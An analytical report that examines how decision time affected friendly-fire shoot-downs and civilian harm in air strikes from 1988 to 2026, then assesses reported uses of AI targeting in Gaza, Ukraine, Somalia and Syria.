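On 8 January 2020, Iran's Revolutionary Guards shot down a Ukrainian Boeing 737 minutes after it left Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Hours earlier, Iran had fired ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops, and its air defence crews expected retaliation. The authorities had still left the airspace open to airliners.

The final report by Iran's civil aviation authority, published in March 2021, traced the accident to an air-defence unit whose crew had moved their launcher and failed to realign its radar with north, so directions on the display were wrong by more than 100 degrees. The airliner took off at 06:12 local time. About two minutes later the operator saw a target that appeared to be approaching from the south-west, although the Boeing was flying away from the airport. He reported it over the communications network,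 but the message did not reach the coordination centre. When no answer came, he judged the target to be a threat and fired without the required permission. About half a minute later he fired a second missile.

Amir Ali Hajizadeh, who commanded the Guards' aerospace force, said that the operator took the airliner for a cruise missile and had ten seconds to decide. The operator probably had more time than he thought, because the departing airliner was not about to hit anything. A missile on the course he saw might have hit something within ten seconds, so the misaligned radar may have created the time pressure as well as the false course.

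With another minute, the operator might have noticed that the target did not behave like a missile, but he might still not have had an answer from the coordination centre, which had never received his message. Iran had better opportunities to prevent the accident earlier, when the crew set up the radar and when officials decided to keep the airport open. This account comes from Iran, which fired the missiles. In 2021, a Canadian government forensic team found no evidence of a premeditated attack, but it blamed Iran's civil and military authorities more broadly for failing to manage the danger.

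### USS Gettysburg and the returning F/A-18s

Late on 21 December 2024 (GMT), the American cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at F/A-18s that were returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first missile destroyed a jet after its crew had ejected. The second passed one or two aircraft lengths behind another jet and fell into the sea.

The US Navy released a partly redacted investigation a year later. The following sequence of events comes from that investigation, as reported in Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) and TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

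- **The weeks before.** The ship's IFF failed intermittently, and so did Link 16, the data network through which ships and aircraft share information such as their positions. The Gettysburg spent only 7 of the 45 days before the shoot-down with the carrier's group.
- **About 17:00.** American aircraft set out to strike the Houthis, the armed group in Yemen that had been attacking ships. The Gettysburg was responsible for the group's air defence but had not taken part in planning the mission.
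- **About 18:00 to just after 21:00.** Link 16 stopped working. The Houthis responded earlier than expected with drones and anti-ship missiles, and commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to defence.
- **Shortly before 23:25.** The ship reduced its radar coverage so that its helicopter could land, and an early-warning aircraft overhead had radar problems. Observers on the ship believed that all friendly aircraft had landed, and the two returning jets carried the label "unknown".
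- **23:25 to 23:26.** The ship fired at both jets. On the strike group's staff, a military lawyer noticed friendly markings on what others had called an anti-ship missile. Somebody called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us."
- **Until about 23:30.** The strike group's battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes.

According to TWZ, nobody had properly reported these faults up the chain of command, and the crew on duty did not know that the IFF was not working. A jet's failure to reply was therefore very weak evidence that it was hostile, but the crew had no reason to discount it.

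The investigators judged the captain's decision to fire "neither responsible nor prudent" given all the information available to him, and found that people at several levels could have prevented the accident. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the misidentification to too little joint training, a lack of forceful backup from others on the ship and poor cohesion across the strike group. A Navy official told TWZ and other reporters that the IFF problem was not confined to cruisers, and another said more than $55 million had been spent on repairs to Aegis since the accident.

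The Navy's public summary omits how long the captain had to decide. A few more minutes would probably have saved the jet, since its crew was preparing to land on the carrier, but a real anti-ship missile might have hit a vessel in that time. The IFF had also been failing for weeks, which left time to repair it or at least warn the people on duty. Once the first missile was launched, a cease-fire order would have taken seconds, so a lack of time is unlikely to explain the five minutes that passed without one.

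### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

The most recent case came on 2 March 2026, during the American and Israeli war against Iran. Three US F-15Es went down over Kuwait at about 7 a.m. local time, and all six people on board ejected safely. CENTCOM announced in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) that Kuwaiti air defences had shot the jets down by mistake while Iran was attacking with aircraft, missiles and drones.

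That wording suggests missiles fired from the ground, but another fighter may have shot the jets down. Unnamed sources quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* suspected at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18 and said ground fire was no longer the leading theory. CENTCOM declined to comment on this. In June, CBS News' *Pilot of fighter jet downed over Iran was previously shot down* (2026) still described the loss as Kuwaiti friendly fire. In September, *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) reported that the Congressional Research Service also listed the three jets as friendly-fire losses.

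None of these accounts establishes what the Kuwaiti crews saw, whether the F-15Es' transponders were on or how long anyone had to decide, so the case is not yet evidence about decision time. If one pilot did shoot down all three jets, it would show that a person can quickly repeat a mistaken identification, as a faulty automatic weapon can. A former US fighter pilot told the magazine that a pilot who gets no friendly reply should then identify the other aircraft by sight. That check would have taken more time, but it is unclear whether the shooter lacked the time or had it but skipped the check.

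### What the cases have in common

The table covers the five cases with published findings.

| Case | Time available | Operating mode | Machine error | Human error | Missing information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | About 3 minutes 40 seconds from the captain's first awareness to his decision | Captain approved the launch | None found in Aegis, though the large screens did not display altitude | Crew misread the altitude and linked the wrong IFF code to the airliner | Confirmation that this was a scheduled flight |
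| Tornado, 2003 | About 1 minute | Crew fired after the system had classified the target | Classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile under broad criteria | Crew trusted the classification and did not wait | IFF reply, unencrypted codes, wider picture of the airspace |
| F/A-18, 2003 | A few seconds after the change of mode; total not given by CNA | Automatic firing in operate mode | Classified the jet as a ballistic missile | Operator changed the mode without examining the track | Link between the track and the report that the jets were friendly |
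| Flight 752, 2020 | 10 seconds, according to Hajizadeh | Operator fired | Wrong directions on the display, caused by the crew's misalignment | Crew misaligned the radar; operator fired without permission | Answer from the coordination centre |
| F/A-18, 2024 | Not given in the Navy's summary | Captain decided to fire | IFF and Link 16 faults | Crew misidentified the jets; nobody ordered a cease-fire for almost five minutes | That the IFF was not working and friendly jets were still airborne |

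The times range from seconds to nearly four minutes, and the longest known one ended in the worst loss of life. A system firing automatically shot down the F/A-18 in 2003, but a person chose to fire in the other four cases. CNA uses the 2003 case, among others, to argue that involving a human in the final decision does not guarantee a good outcome, and these accidents support that view. They fit less well with its argument that autonomous weapons might be easier to use safely in air defence because civilians there are rare or easy to identify, since two of the five shoot-downs killed a total of 466 people aboard airliners.

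In every case somebody else had the missing information or could have supplied it. The captain of the Sides had judged the airliner harmless, an early-warning aircraft had identified the F/A-18s in Iraq, and the carrier's air wing knew it still had jets in the air. Extra seconds help most when that person can reach the crew. If the data network is down or the message doesn't reach them, a crew may learn little by waiting longer. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of automation in air defence, is therefore right to treat Iran Air 655, Flight 752 and the Patriot losses as problems of interaction between humans and machines instead of failures of one or the other.

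ARI, a group that lobbies for AI legislation in the United States, points out that older systems such as Patriot and Aegis follow fixed rules, so engineers can work out afterwards why an input led to a particular output. The Tornado's descent met the rules for an anti-radiation missile, and programmers could narrow those rules. ARI argues that systems based on machine learning fail less predictably and that their failures are much harder to trace. If so, investigators may find future accidents harder to explain.

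### Why accident reports give no error rate

Accident reports leave out successful engagements. Almost all close-in defence involves short decision times, even when it succeeds, so the fact that crews were short of time in most accidents does not prove that this caused them. A researcher would need to know whether crews with less time made mistakes more often than crews with more, which cannot be learned from accident reports alone.

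The Patriot's error rate in 2003 depends on what the mistakes are measured against. The Defense Science Board judged eight of the nine missile engagements successes and the ninth a probable success. Patriots also shot down two friendly aircraft. Counting only those eleven targets, 18% were friendly. Measured against the 41,000 sorties, the rate was one mistake per 20,500 flights. The Board also noted that the 60 Patriot units in the field may have had millions of opportunities to observe friendly aircraft. If there were two million, the rate was one fatal mistake per million opportunities.

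All three figures are arithmetically correct, but none measures the probability that a crew with one minute to decide will shoot down a friendly aircraft. The count of eleven is also uncertain, because one briefing to the Board covered "Patriot Volleys 2-15". That implies at least 15 volleys, though some may have been repeat shots at the same target.

Published counts of the times crews held fire are harder to find. Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* reports, citing a CENTCOM spokesperson, that Patriots did not fire at another six Iraqi missiles because of where they were likely to land. Those decisions were correct, but they involved real missiles, not aircraft that resembled missiles. In the Red Sea, the Houthis tried to engage American naval forces more than 200 times, according to a chart in the Navy's investigation cited by Air Force Times. That figure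 gives a sense of how much practice and strain the crews had, but not of how many friendly aircraft they nearly fired at.

Hindsight and secrecy also distort the findings. Investigators know that the aircraft was friendly, which makes each missed clue look more obvious than it did at the time. The armed forces also control what the public learns. According to a Washington Post report reposted by the AI Incident Database, the release of the findings on White's death was delayed by more than 20 months. The US Navy blacked out many of the conclusions about the Gettysburg.

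The Gettysburg's crew also targeted a third F/A-18 that night but did not fire at it. The public knows about this near miss only because investigators were examining the ship's earlier shoot-down of another jet.

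## Civilian harm in planned, short-notice and self-defence strikes

Armed forces attack ground targets far more often than they shoot down the wrong aircraft, so records of ground strikes should be a better guide to whether errors increase as decision time shrinks. In Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria, American and allied forces hit some targets after weeks of planning and others within minutes. People made the decision in both kinds of strike, so these records don't cover the separate problem of machines that fire by themselves.

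### Air strikes in Afghanistan from 2006 to 2008

Human Rights Watch's *Troops in Contact* (2008) compared planned and unplanned air strikes, using a database of every reported air strike in Afghanistan from November 2005 to July 2008. "Troops in contact" is a military term for ground troops who meet the enemy unexpectedly and often call for aircraft. The averages below are calculated from the published counts.

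| Period | Strikes that killed civilians | Civilians killed | Average deaths per deadly strike | Deadly strikes that may have been planned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 13 | 116 | 8.9 | 1 |
| 2007 | 22 | 321 | 14.6 | 1 |
| January to July 2008 | 12 | 119 | 9.9 | 0 |
| Total | 47 | 556 | 11.8 | 2 |

Two attacks were counted as planned air strikes, but both classifications are uncertain. The 2006 strike killed four people in a house, and Human Rights Watch could not establish whether it was planned. The 2007 strike killed seven people at a religious school, but military sources suggested that it was a rocket attack rather than an air strike. If both count, planned strikes made up 4% of the deadly strikes and caused 2% of the deaths. NATO and US Central Command disputed the overall figures, according to AIN's *Report Scores Civilian Deaths, Shortcomings in U.S./NATO Afghan Air Ops* (2008).

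The low count of planned strikes that killed civilians in this table does not show that planned strikes were safer, because Human Rights Watch did not publish how many strikes of each kind took place. Suppose there were 1,000 strikes in all. If 300 were planned, 0.7% of planned strikes killed civilians, compared with 6.4% of unplanned ones. If only 50 were planned, the rates are nearly equal, at 4.0% and 4.7%. The second case is plausible, since a former US Navy lawyer who advised on strikes writes in Lawfare's *Airstrikes, Civilian Casualties, and the Role of JAGs in the Targeting Process* that the vast majority of American targeting over the previous 20 years was dynamic.

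Human Rights Watch attributes the difference to the checks that planning allows. Before a planned strike, observers or sensors watched the place for hours or days to learn its "pattern of life", meaning who normally came and went. Staff made a formal estimate of the risk to civilians, and the pilot had to identify the target by sight and could call off the attack. When troops were in contact with the enemy, one of the few checks was a quick estimate by the air controller on the ground, who might be under fire.

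However, some of the deadliest unplanned strikes came hours after the fighting began. After the bombing of a village in Sangin district in May 2007, a villager said that the Taliban had shot at foreign vehicles at about 4 p.m. and that aircraft had bombed the village at 10 p.m. At least 21 civilians died. The US Army described a 16-hour battle in which its troops remained under fire.

In Nijrab district two months earlier, a rocket aimed at an American outpost missed and hurt nobody. Pilots reported two armed men entering a compound, and the outpost shelled the area with mortars for an hour. An aircraft then dropped two 2,000-pound bombs on a house and killed nine civilians. A relative said American soldiers had searched that house the day before and seen women and children there. If so, someone at the outpost may have known who lived in the house and had an hour to warn the others. Calling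 a strike "unplanned" is therefore a poor guide to how much time people had before it.

### Other differences between planned and short-notice strikes

Short-notice strikes also differ from planned ones in where they happen, who calls for them and what they hit. Most obviously, friendly troops are often in danger nearby, which makes holding fire more dangerous. Many of the troops who called for aircraft in Afghanistan were special forces in small, lightly armed teams that had few other ways to survive an attack by a larger group. The US Department of Defense's *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* (2010), better known as the Joint Civilian Casualty Study, found that special forces' targeting operations, including the air strikes they directed, accounted for about half of all civilian casualties caused by the US between 2007 and mid-2009.

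The rules on self-defence also set a lower threshold for firing. Both NATO and the United States let troops call in air strikes against "hostile intent". A US general told Human Rights Watch that NATO defined this as "manifest and overwhelming force" and the United States as "the threat of the imminent use of force", and that "imminent" did not have to mean instantaneous. According to the Joint Civilian Casualty Study, allied troops who faced hostile intent but were not in immediate danger had to confirm that there were no collateral damage concerns before firing, while American troops in the same position could treat the engagement as self-defence and fire without meeting all these requirements. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *Tackling Tough Choices* (2016) attributed wrong judgements of hostile intent in Afghanistan and Iraq to both flaws in the rule and poor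 application in the field.

Civilian harm varies greatly with the type of target. Among US air strikes that harmed civilians between 2007 and mid-2009, those on or beside a walled compound killed an average of 10 civilians and wounded four, while those on other targets killed an average of one and wounded none. Troops under fire from a house will often ask for it to be bombed, whereas deliberate targets, according to the Navy lawyer, are often clearly military objects, such as a base or a tank. An analyst would need to compare planned and unplanned strikes on compounds to separate the effect of decision time from that of the building.

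Terrain can also affect the figures. Civilian deaths from air strikes fell sharply in the second half of 2007, after NATO tightened its rules, even though aircraft were dropping more bombs. Human Rights Watch thought a main reason was that the strikes had moved to mountains where few people lived.

Troops usually have worse intelligence in a surprise encounter. They often walk into an ambush because nobody knew that insurgents were there, and in that case it is also more likely that nobody knows which families are at home. *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* (2013), a paper by Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis, a Pentagon office that collects lessons from operations, reports that concern about civilian deaths in the 2003 invasion of Iraq centred on urgent strikes against Iraqi leaders in cities, while an outside assessment judged pre-planned attacks relatively effective at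 limiting harm. That assessment, Human Rights Watch's *Off Target* (2003), found that the strikes on leaders relied on satellite-phone locations accurate only to about 100 metres, so a pilot would not have known which house to hit even with another hour of planning.

The counts also depend on who investigates. Reliable figures for Afghanistan began only in 2009, the eighth year of the war. In 2022 the research organisation RAND published a review, ordered by Congress, of the Pentagon's civilian-casualty policies. The Navy lawyer compares that review with several other reports and writes that all of them faulted how the military investigated and reported claims of harm. He adds that the reports found mistakes more likely in dynamic and self-defence strikes than in deliberate ones, but he gives no rates. Uneven investigation could distort the comparison in either direction. Troops in a village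 may see the bodies after a strike they called for, while the site of a planned strike far from any patrol may never be visited.

### Misidentification and the drone comparison

Civilians die in air strikes mainly because an attack on a real enemy also hits people nearby or because the attackers mistake civilians for the enemy. CNA found that misidentification accounted for about half of all civilian casualties caused by US forces in Afghanistan. The 2013 Pentagon paper adds that it often happened in self-defence, when troops judged people hostile for behaviour such as digging beside a road used by military vehicles.

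The finding is important because smaller, more accurate bombs do little to prevent misidentification. If a pilot mistakes a farmer for a fighter, an accurate strike will still kill the farmer. But CNA does not divide these cases by the time available, so the figure of one half does not show how many a delay would have prevented.

In the period CNA examined in Afghanistan, drones caused civilian-casualty incidents at ten times the rate of crewed aircraft, even though a drone can watch a place for many hours, which should give its operators more chances to notice a mistake. CNA blames a complicated chain of command, poor exchange of information and a belief that drones were so precise that they needed less careful procedures. It warns that the result applies only to that time and setting. Drones may also have flown different kinds of missions. Even so, the size of the difference suggests that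 watching for longer is not enough to prevent errors.

Planned strikes can also rest on a misidentification. In 1991 American aircraft bombed the Amiriyah shelter in Baghdad, which planners had taken for a military command bunker, and killed some 400 civilians. That is more than two-thirds of the deaths Human Rights Watch counted in all 47 deadly strikes in Afghanistan. The strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in 2026 raised similar concerns. Such disasters are rare, so 31 months without one is limited evidence that planned strikes are safe.

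### How ISAF moved decisions earlier

Before 2009, the International Security Assistance Force (ISAF), the NATO-led mission in Afghanistan, tried several times to reduce civilian harm. It agreed rules with President Hamid Karzai in 2005, and in 2007 and 2008 it issued "tactical directives", which told troops how the commander wanted them to use force. These measures did not stop the worst incidents.

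In May 2009, American air strikes near Bala Balouk in Farah province killed at least 26 civilians by US estimates. The investigation by US Central Command (2009) found that the strikes before about 6.10 p.m. had followed all guidance. It also found that three strikes by a B-1B bomber after sunset had complied with the law of armed conflict but not with all of the guidance, and that the failure to follow the guidance had probably led to civilian casualties.

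General Stanley McChrystal took command of ISAF soon afterwards and issued a new directive in July 2009. The Joint Civilian Casualty Study found that the directive was worded much like earlier ones, and that his constant attention to civilian casualties probably made the larger difference. He raised them in daily briefings and questioned subordinates about them. Some units turned the directive into practice scenarios for their crews.

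According to CNA, ISAF reduced the number of decisions that people had to make under time pressure. Staff used surveillance before an operation to learn what normal life in an area looked like, so that troops would be less likely to mistake farming for bomb-laying. Planners also considered the risk to civilians when they chose where to put their forces. For example, they might place snipers on high ground the night before, so that a patrol under fire from a compound would have a safer option than a bomb, even though it had no more time to react.

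Marines in southern Afghanistan told the study's researchers that they had come to depend on air strikes because the strikes were quick and decisive. They said that after the directive they used air strikes on compounds only as a last resort and went back to small arms and manoeuvre. Aircraft also used smaller weapons and flew low passes to frighten fighters away.

There is fairly good evidence that civilian harm from air strikes fell, but weaker evidence that harm fell overall. Between 2009 and the first half of 2010, total civilian casualties caused by coalition forces stayed roughly constant while troop numbers and the pace of operations grew. Casualties from air strikes fell, but those from direct fire on the ground and from "escalation of force" rose. Escalation of force, in which troops warn and then shoot at people who approach a checkpoint or convoy, became the largest cause of harm.

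Shortland's *Recounting the Dead* found that civilian casualties caused by ISAF fell overall between 2010 and 2013, with differences between air power and ground operations. The figures come from ISAF's own tracking teams, according to the Nuhanovic Foundation's summary of the study.

The 2013 Pentagon paper concludes that these efforts had no apparent adverse effect on the mission and did not increase friendly casualties. However, Larry Lewis, an analyst at CNA, wrote or co-wrote that paper, the 2010 study and CNA's 2018 report, so the three do not independently confirm one another. No reliable baseline exists from before 2009, and the published analysis adjusts for the number of troops and significant incidents but gives no rate per air strike. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from dropping fewer bombs, and part from the higher threshold that McChrystal demanded, rather than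 from moving decisions earlier.

Some soldiers thought the changes did have drawbacks. Most of those the study's researchers pressed for specifics said air support might arrive late. Others thought disengaging let the enemy regroup and attack again. Some misunderstood the directive or received stricter versions from lower-level commanders. In the Ganjgal valley in September 2009, troops blamed the directive when air support did not come, but an investigation found that communications at their higher headquarters had broken down. The Nation (2013) drew on the same research and its own interviews to report that the directives were "less than ideally effective".

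More review did not always improve decisions either. It could just slow them down when the reviewer knew less than the person asking to fire. In one engagement, a controller who had already dropped several 500-pound bombs on a compound without success asked for a 2,000-pound bomb. An operations officer at headquarters, who had not followed the fight closely, heard colleagues shouting about the larger bomb, thought the controller was being too aggressive and told him to use another 500-pound one. The officer's caution may have protected civilians, but it was based on a misreading of the situation.

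At a checkpoint, an approaching driver may be only seconds away. In Iraq, escalation of force caused more than 500 civilian casualties in the first half of 2005. The rate per vehicle is unknown because nobody published how many vehicles approached American checkpoints and convoys in those months. The 2013 paper recommends warning tools such as flares and dazzling lasers, partly because they give soldiers longer to judge what a driver intends. At 10 metres per second, a driver who notices a warning 400 metres from the barrier is still 40 seconds away, compared with 20 seconds at 200 metres.

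### Strikes on threats that seemed imminent

In Kunar province on 15 May 2011, American soldiers at a mountain observation post saw four people on the next ridge who seemed to be digging and moving rocks. Insurgents had attacked the post every day for a week, sometimes from near that spot. None of the four wore a headscarf, so the soldiers took them for men. One seemed to have a weapon slung over their back. The commander approved an attack in self-defence. An hour later, police reported that it had killed one girl and wounded four others, all aged 6 to 17. They had been cutting grass for their animals with metal sickles and carrying it in their scarves.

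The soldiers may have acted too quickly, and a few more minutes or a better telescope might have revealed the sickles. The people on the ridge had not fired, though, and CNA does not report how long the soldiers watched them or how soon they had to act. After a week of attacks, the soldiers had good reason to expect another, and such an expectation makes weak evidence look stronger and lowers the threshold for firing. If the soldiers could have stayed under cover and kept watching, the time pressure came partly from their own belief about what the girls were about to do.

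In February 2010, after a firefight, American snipers shot a man who had climbed out of a ditch holding something that looked like a weapon. Afghan police beside the snipers then recognised him as a local farmer, and asking them before firing might have taken only seconds.

Nine days later, on 21 February, a US special forces team in Uruzgan province was waiting for daylight when it received intelligence of a coming attack. A Predator drone found two vehicles heading towards the team and followed them for about three and a half hours. In that time a third vehicle joined them, they changed direction several times, and their passengers stopped to pray. By the end they had moved away from the team and were about 12 kilometres from it. Helicopters then attacked the vehicles as an immediate threat. The US Department of Defense says 23 civilians were killed and 12 wounded.

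Analysts watching the drone's video had reported children, but could not talk directly to the troops in Afghanistan. Their messages went through the drone's crew, who described the scene to the ground team in more threatening terms. Although the crew had many chances to correct their account over three and a half hours, they did not pass on the most important fact, the report of children, to the ground commander.

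The helicopter pilots stopped firing when they saw people in bright clothes of a kind that Afghan women wear. A few seconds of the right evidence was enough to stop an attack that hours of watching had not prevented. The vehicles' distance and direction also suggest that there was still time to decide. The team could have waited to see whether the vehicles turned back, but once people had accepted that an attack was imminent, waiting seemed dangerous and the usual reasons to check no longer persuaded them.

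The US strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021 followed a similar pattern. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber had killed 13 American service members and some 170 Afghans at the airport during the evacuation. American forces had intelligence about another attack involving a white Toyota Corolla, a common car in the city. Drones followed one for about eight hours, and observers interpreted its stops and the containers men loaded into it as preparations for a bombing. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation, and reporters for *The New York Times* found that the containers probably held water. The missile killed Ahmadi and nine other civilians, seven of them children, as he arrived home.

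Lieutenant General Sami Said, the US Air Force's inspector general, reviewed the strike and found no violation of the law. He blamed execution errors, poor communication and confirmation bias (reading new evidence as support for what one already believes). The video showed a child near the car two minutes before the launch, though Said thought this was easy to miss in real time. He recommended that strike teams include someone whose job is to challenge the prevailing view.

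In Kabul, eight hours of surveillance did not weaken the observers' original theory and probably strengthened it, because they saw each ordinary errand as another suspicious stop. Extra hours of watching add almost nothing if observers interpret everything they see in the same way, just as extra radar readings add little if they share the same error. But the last look at the courtyard was short, and another few minutes might have revealed the children.

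The Joint Civilian Casualty Study separates two questions that people merged in these cases: whether the behaviour is really hostile, and whether the threat is immediate. A vehicle full of fighters 12 kilometres away may be hostile without being immediate. If troops have to answer both questions, they may find that they still have time to keep watching, which they would give up by treating hostility as proof of urgency.

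### The self-defence label in Syria

A force can also label a strike urgent for procedural reasons. During the war against the Islamic State, a secret American strike cell called Talon Anvil directed many of the air strikes in Syria. In 2021 *The New York Times* reported, from interviews with current and former officials, that the cell often described strikes as self-defence because this let it act faster and with fewer checks. An Air Force officer who had reviewed the strikes of the task force that ran the cell told the newspaper that about 80% were labelled self-defence. Writing in Lawfare, a former adviser to a different strike cell called the claim that personnel deliberately used the label this way "troubling".

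A strike can legitimately be labelled self-defence even when no American is in danger. US rules allowed strikes to defend allied troops, and America's Syrian allies were fighting on the ground for much of this period, so a share of 80% does not prove that the label was misused. Better evidence would be a list of strikes showing how far each target was from friendly troops, what it was doing and how long the cell had watched it, but neither the military nor the newspaper has published one.

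The best-known case is a strike near the town of Baghuz on 18 March 2019, which killed dozens of people. When *The New York Times* reported it in 2021, US Central Command said the strike was legitimate self-defence in support of Syrian forces under attack. It acknowledged 80 deaths and identified 16 of the dead as fighters and four as civilians, but said it could not determine the status of the other 60.

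Secretary of Defense Lloyd Austin then ordered General Michael Garrett to carry out a new review, which the Pentagon summarised in 2022. Garrett found that the commander responsible had not broken the rules of engagement or the law of war, though some of the information he relied on was inaccurate. Garrett also criticised how the military had reported and investigated the strike. His review covered only this strike and did not settle the wider claim about Talon Anvil. In January 2022 Austin had also ordered a plan to reduce civilian harm across the armed forces.

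If strike cells did misuse the label, they also distorted the records that researchers need. Suppose a force carries out 100 real self-defence strikes, of which 5 harm civilians, and 100 offensive strikes that it calls self-defence to avoid review, of which 15 harm civilians. The records will show 200 self-defence strikes with a harm rate of 10%, twice the rate for the real ones. An analyst who had only the labels would blame urgency for harm that came from skipping the review.

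## AI in targeting as observed in Gaza, Ukraine, Somalia and Iran

Even strike records with accurate labels would usually not show which parts of the work were done by software. AI systems now change the time available at several points on the engagement continuum. Software that sorts intelligence can cut the preparation of a planned strike from hours to minutes. It can also produce targets faster than analysts can, so each target may get less attention even when none is urgent. Near the fast end of the continuum, guidance software lets a small drone finish its attack after losing contact with its pilot.

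Most public knowledge of these systems comes from officials and companies who defend their own work, insiders who talk to journalists, and outside groups that count the dead.

### Gospel and Lavender in Gaza

The best-known accounts of AI in Gaza come from the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham, writing for +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner Local Call. In November 2023 he described the Gospel, a system that recommends buildings and other structures to attack. The Israeli military had already publicly described the Gospel as a tool that gives recommendations to a human analyst. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the military, said that Israel used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza and that its new system produced 100 a day in the war of May 2021. That is roughly 730 times the earlier daily rate, although an army at war also assigns more people to find targets.

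In April 2024 Abraham described Lavender, a system for targeting people, citing six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked with such systems. They said Lavender scored Gaza residents from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants, and staff chose the score above which a person became a possible target. By their account, Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people, and the army let officers rely on the list after a check of several hundred cases found about 90% of them correct. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to make sure that it was a man.

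The Israeli military denied this, saying that it used no AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one, that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. A database of this kind could still help to produce a ranked list, so the more important disagreement is about how thoroughly people checked the targets. The six officers had first-hand knowledge, but they were anonymous and outsiders can't confirm their accounts. The military has not released approval records, which could support its denial.

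If the officers are right, the army chose to spend 20 seconds on each review, and the threat did not require it to decide that fast. A suspected militant asleep at home is not about to attack, and the army could usually have looked at him again the next day. Reviewing 37,000 names at 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour shifts. At an hour each, it would take 4,625 shifts. Checking only that each target is male would also miss most of the system's mistakes. If 10% of the list was wrong, that is 3,700 people, and the check would remove only the women among them.

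The officers also told Abraham that the number of targets rose and fell as staff changed the score they required, and that the army accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for one junior militant. In December 2024 *The New York Times* also reported that Israel had loosened its rules after the attacks of 7 October 2023, allowing officers to risk up to 20 civilians in a strike. Because these thresholds also affected how many people died, the death toll in Gaza cannot show how often the software or its reviewers picked the wrong person.

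*Data, Decisions, and Death*, from the research organisation Arab Reform Initiative, sets out the opposing views. The Israeli army argues that its systems make attacks more precise, while Abraham argues that they let Israel achieve the results of carpet bombing with the legitimacy of a data-driven campaign. These claims are partly compatible, because each bomb may hit the intended house while the list of houses grows much faster than anyone can check it.

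### Drones that lose contact with their pilots in Ukraine

In 2026, Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian AI governance researcher, told a human rights commission of the US Congress that AI had shortened decisions in Ukraine from hours to minutes, according to Military Times. She gave this as an example, without measurements. Some of the time saved probably comes from other changes, such as shared digital maps and cheap drones that are already overhead. A unit that used to wait for a reconnaissance flight can now watch live video, whether or not software has marked anything on it.

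A pilot normally steers a small attack drone by watching video from its camera. The link often fails close to the target because the enemy jams it or a hill or building blocks it. With terminal guidance, the pilot selects an object on the screen while the link still works, and software then tracks the object in the image and steers the drone into it during the last seconds of the attack.

If the pilot locks on at 500 metres and the drone flies at 20 metres per second, it will hit 25 seconds later. While the link holds, he can call off the attack for most of that time. If the link fails, his decision time ended when he locked on, and nobody can respond if a family walks out of the building beside the target. The software may also lose the object behind smoke and track a similar one instead. An older drone without guidance would probably have crashed when it lost its link, which might have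 harmed nobody or somebody else.

Kateryna Bondar of CSIS estimated in 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. At 15%, a unit needs almost seven drones on average for one hit, and at 75% it needs one or two. These figures did not come from a controlled trial, and the gain also depends on pilot skill and jamming. In 2024 a specialist at Brave1, a Ukrainian state technology programme, told Reuters that most units already hit with 30% to 50% of their drones, while new pilots might manage only 10%.

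A direct hit on a misidentified van also counts as a success in a hit rate. No published figures compare how often guided and unguided drones hit civilians in Ukraine. Bondar reported that people still decided whether to engage, so this evidence is mostly about machines that carry out human decisions.

A last look before firing can prevent a mistake. The hearing where Mysyshyn spoke opened with the story of Nick Ellison, a US Army squad leader in Kirkuk in 2004, who met two young men firing a machine gun from a car. He saw panic in one man's face and told his soldiers to hold fire. The men were celebrating their brother's wedding. A drone that had locked on to the car could not have used that information. But a live picture protects civilians only if the operator wants to spare them. Human Rights Watch documented Russian drone operators in 2025 who could see whom they were attacking and deliberately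 hunted civilians in Kherson city.

### Project Maven in Somalia and Syria

Project Maven is a Pentagon programme whose name now covers two kinds of software. The older kind uses computer vision algorithms, trained on drone video and other images, to pick out objects such as vehicles. The newer kind, Palantir's Maven Smart System, combines many sources of data and lets staff plan strikes in a single program. Palantir took over a central role after Google left the project in 2018, following protests about Google's part in AI targeting.

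The journalist Katrina Manson reported in her book *Project Maven* that Maven arrived at Baledogle, an air base in Somalia used by American special forces, in December 2017. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) compares American strikes in the two years before and after that date. Shabibi published it on 18 November 2026 with Airwars, a British group that records civilian harm, and The Intercept carried a version titled *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*.

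The counts in the table come from Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), which summarises that analysis. The deaths per strike are calculated from these counts.

| | Two years before December 2017 | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Share of strikes reported to have harmed civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

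The minimum death toll more than tripled, but much of the increase came from a larger number of strikes. At the earlier average of civilians killed per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60. So roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths correspond to the larger number of strikes and 19 to the higher average per strike.

Chance could explain the rise in the share of strikes that harmed civilians, from 1 in 7 of 64 strikes (about 9) to just over 1 in 5 of 153 (about 32). A difference that large would appear about one time in four even if the underlying risk had stayed the same. Shabibi is right that the figures provide no evidence that AI reduced harm, but the numbers are too small to detect a moderate reduction. Even a fall by half, from 14% to 7%, would have been hard to distinguish from chance.

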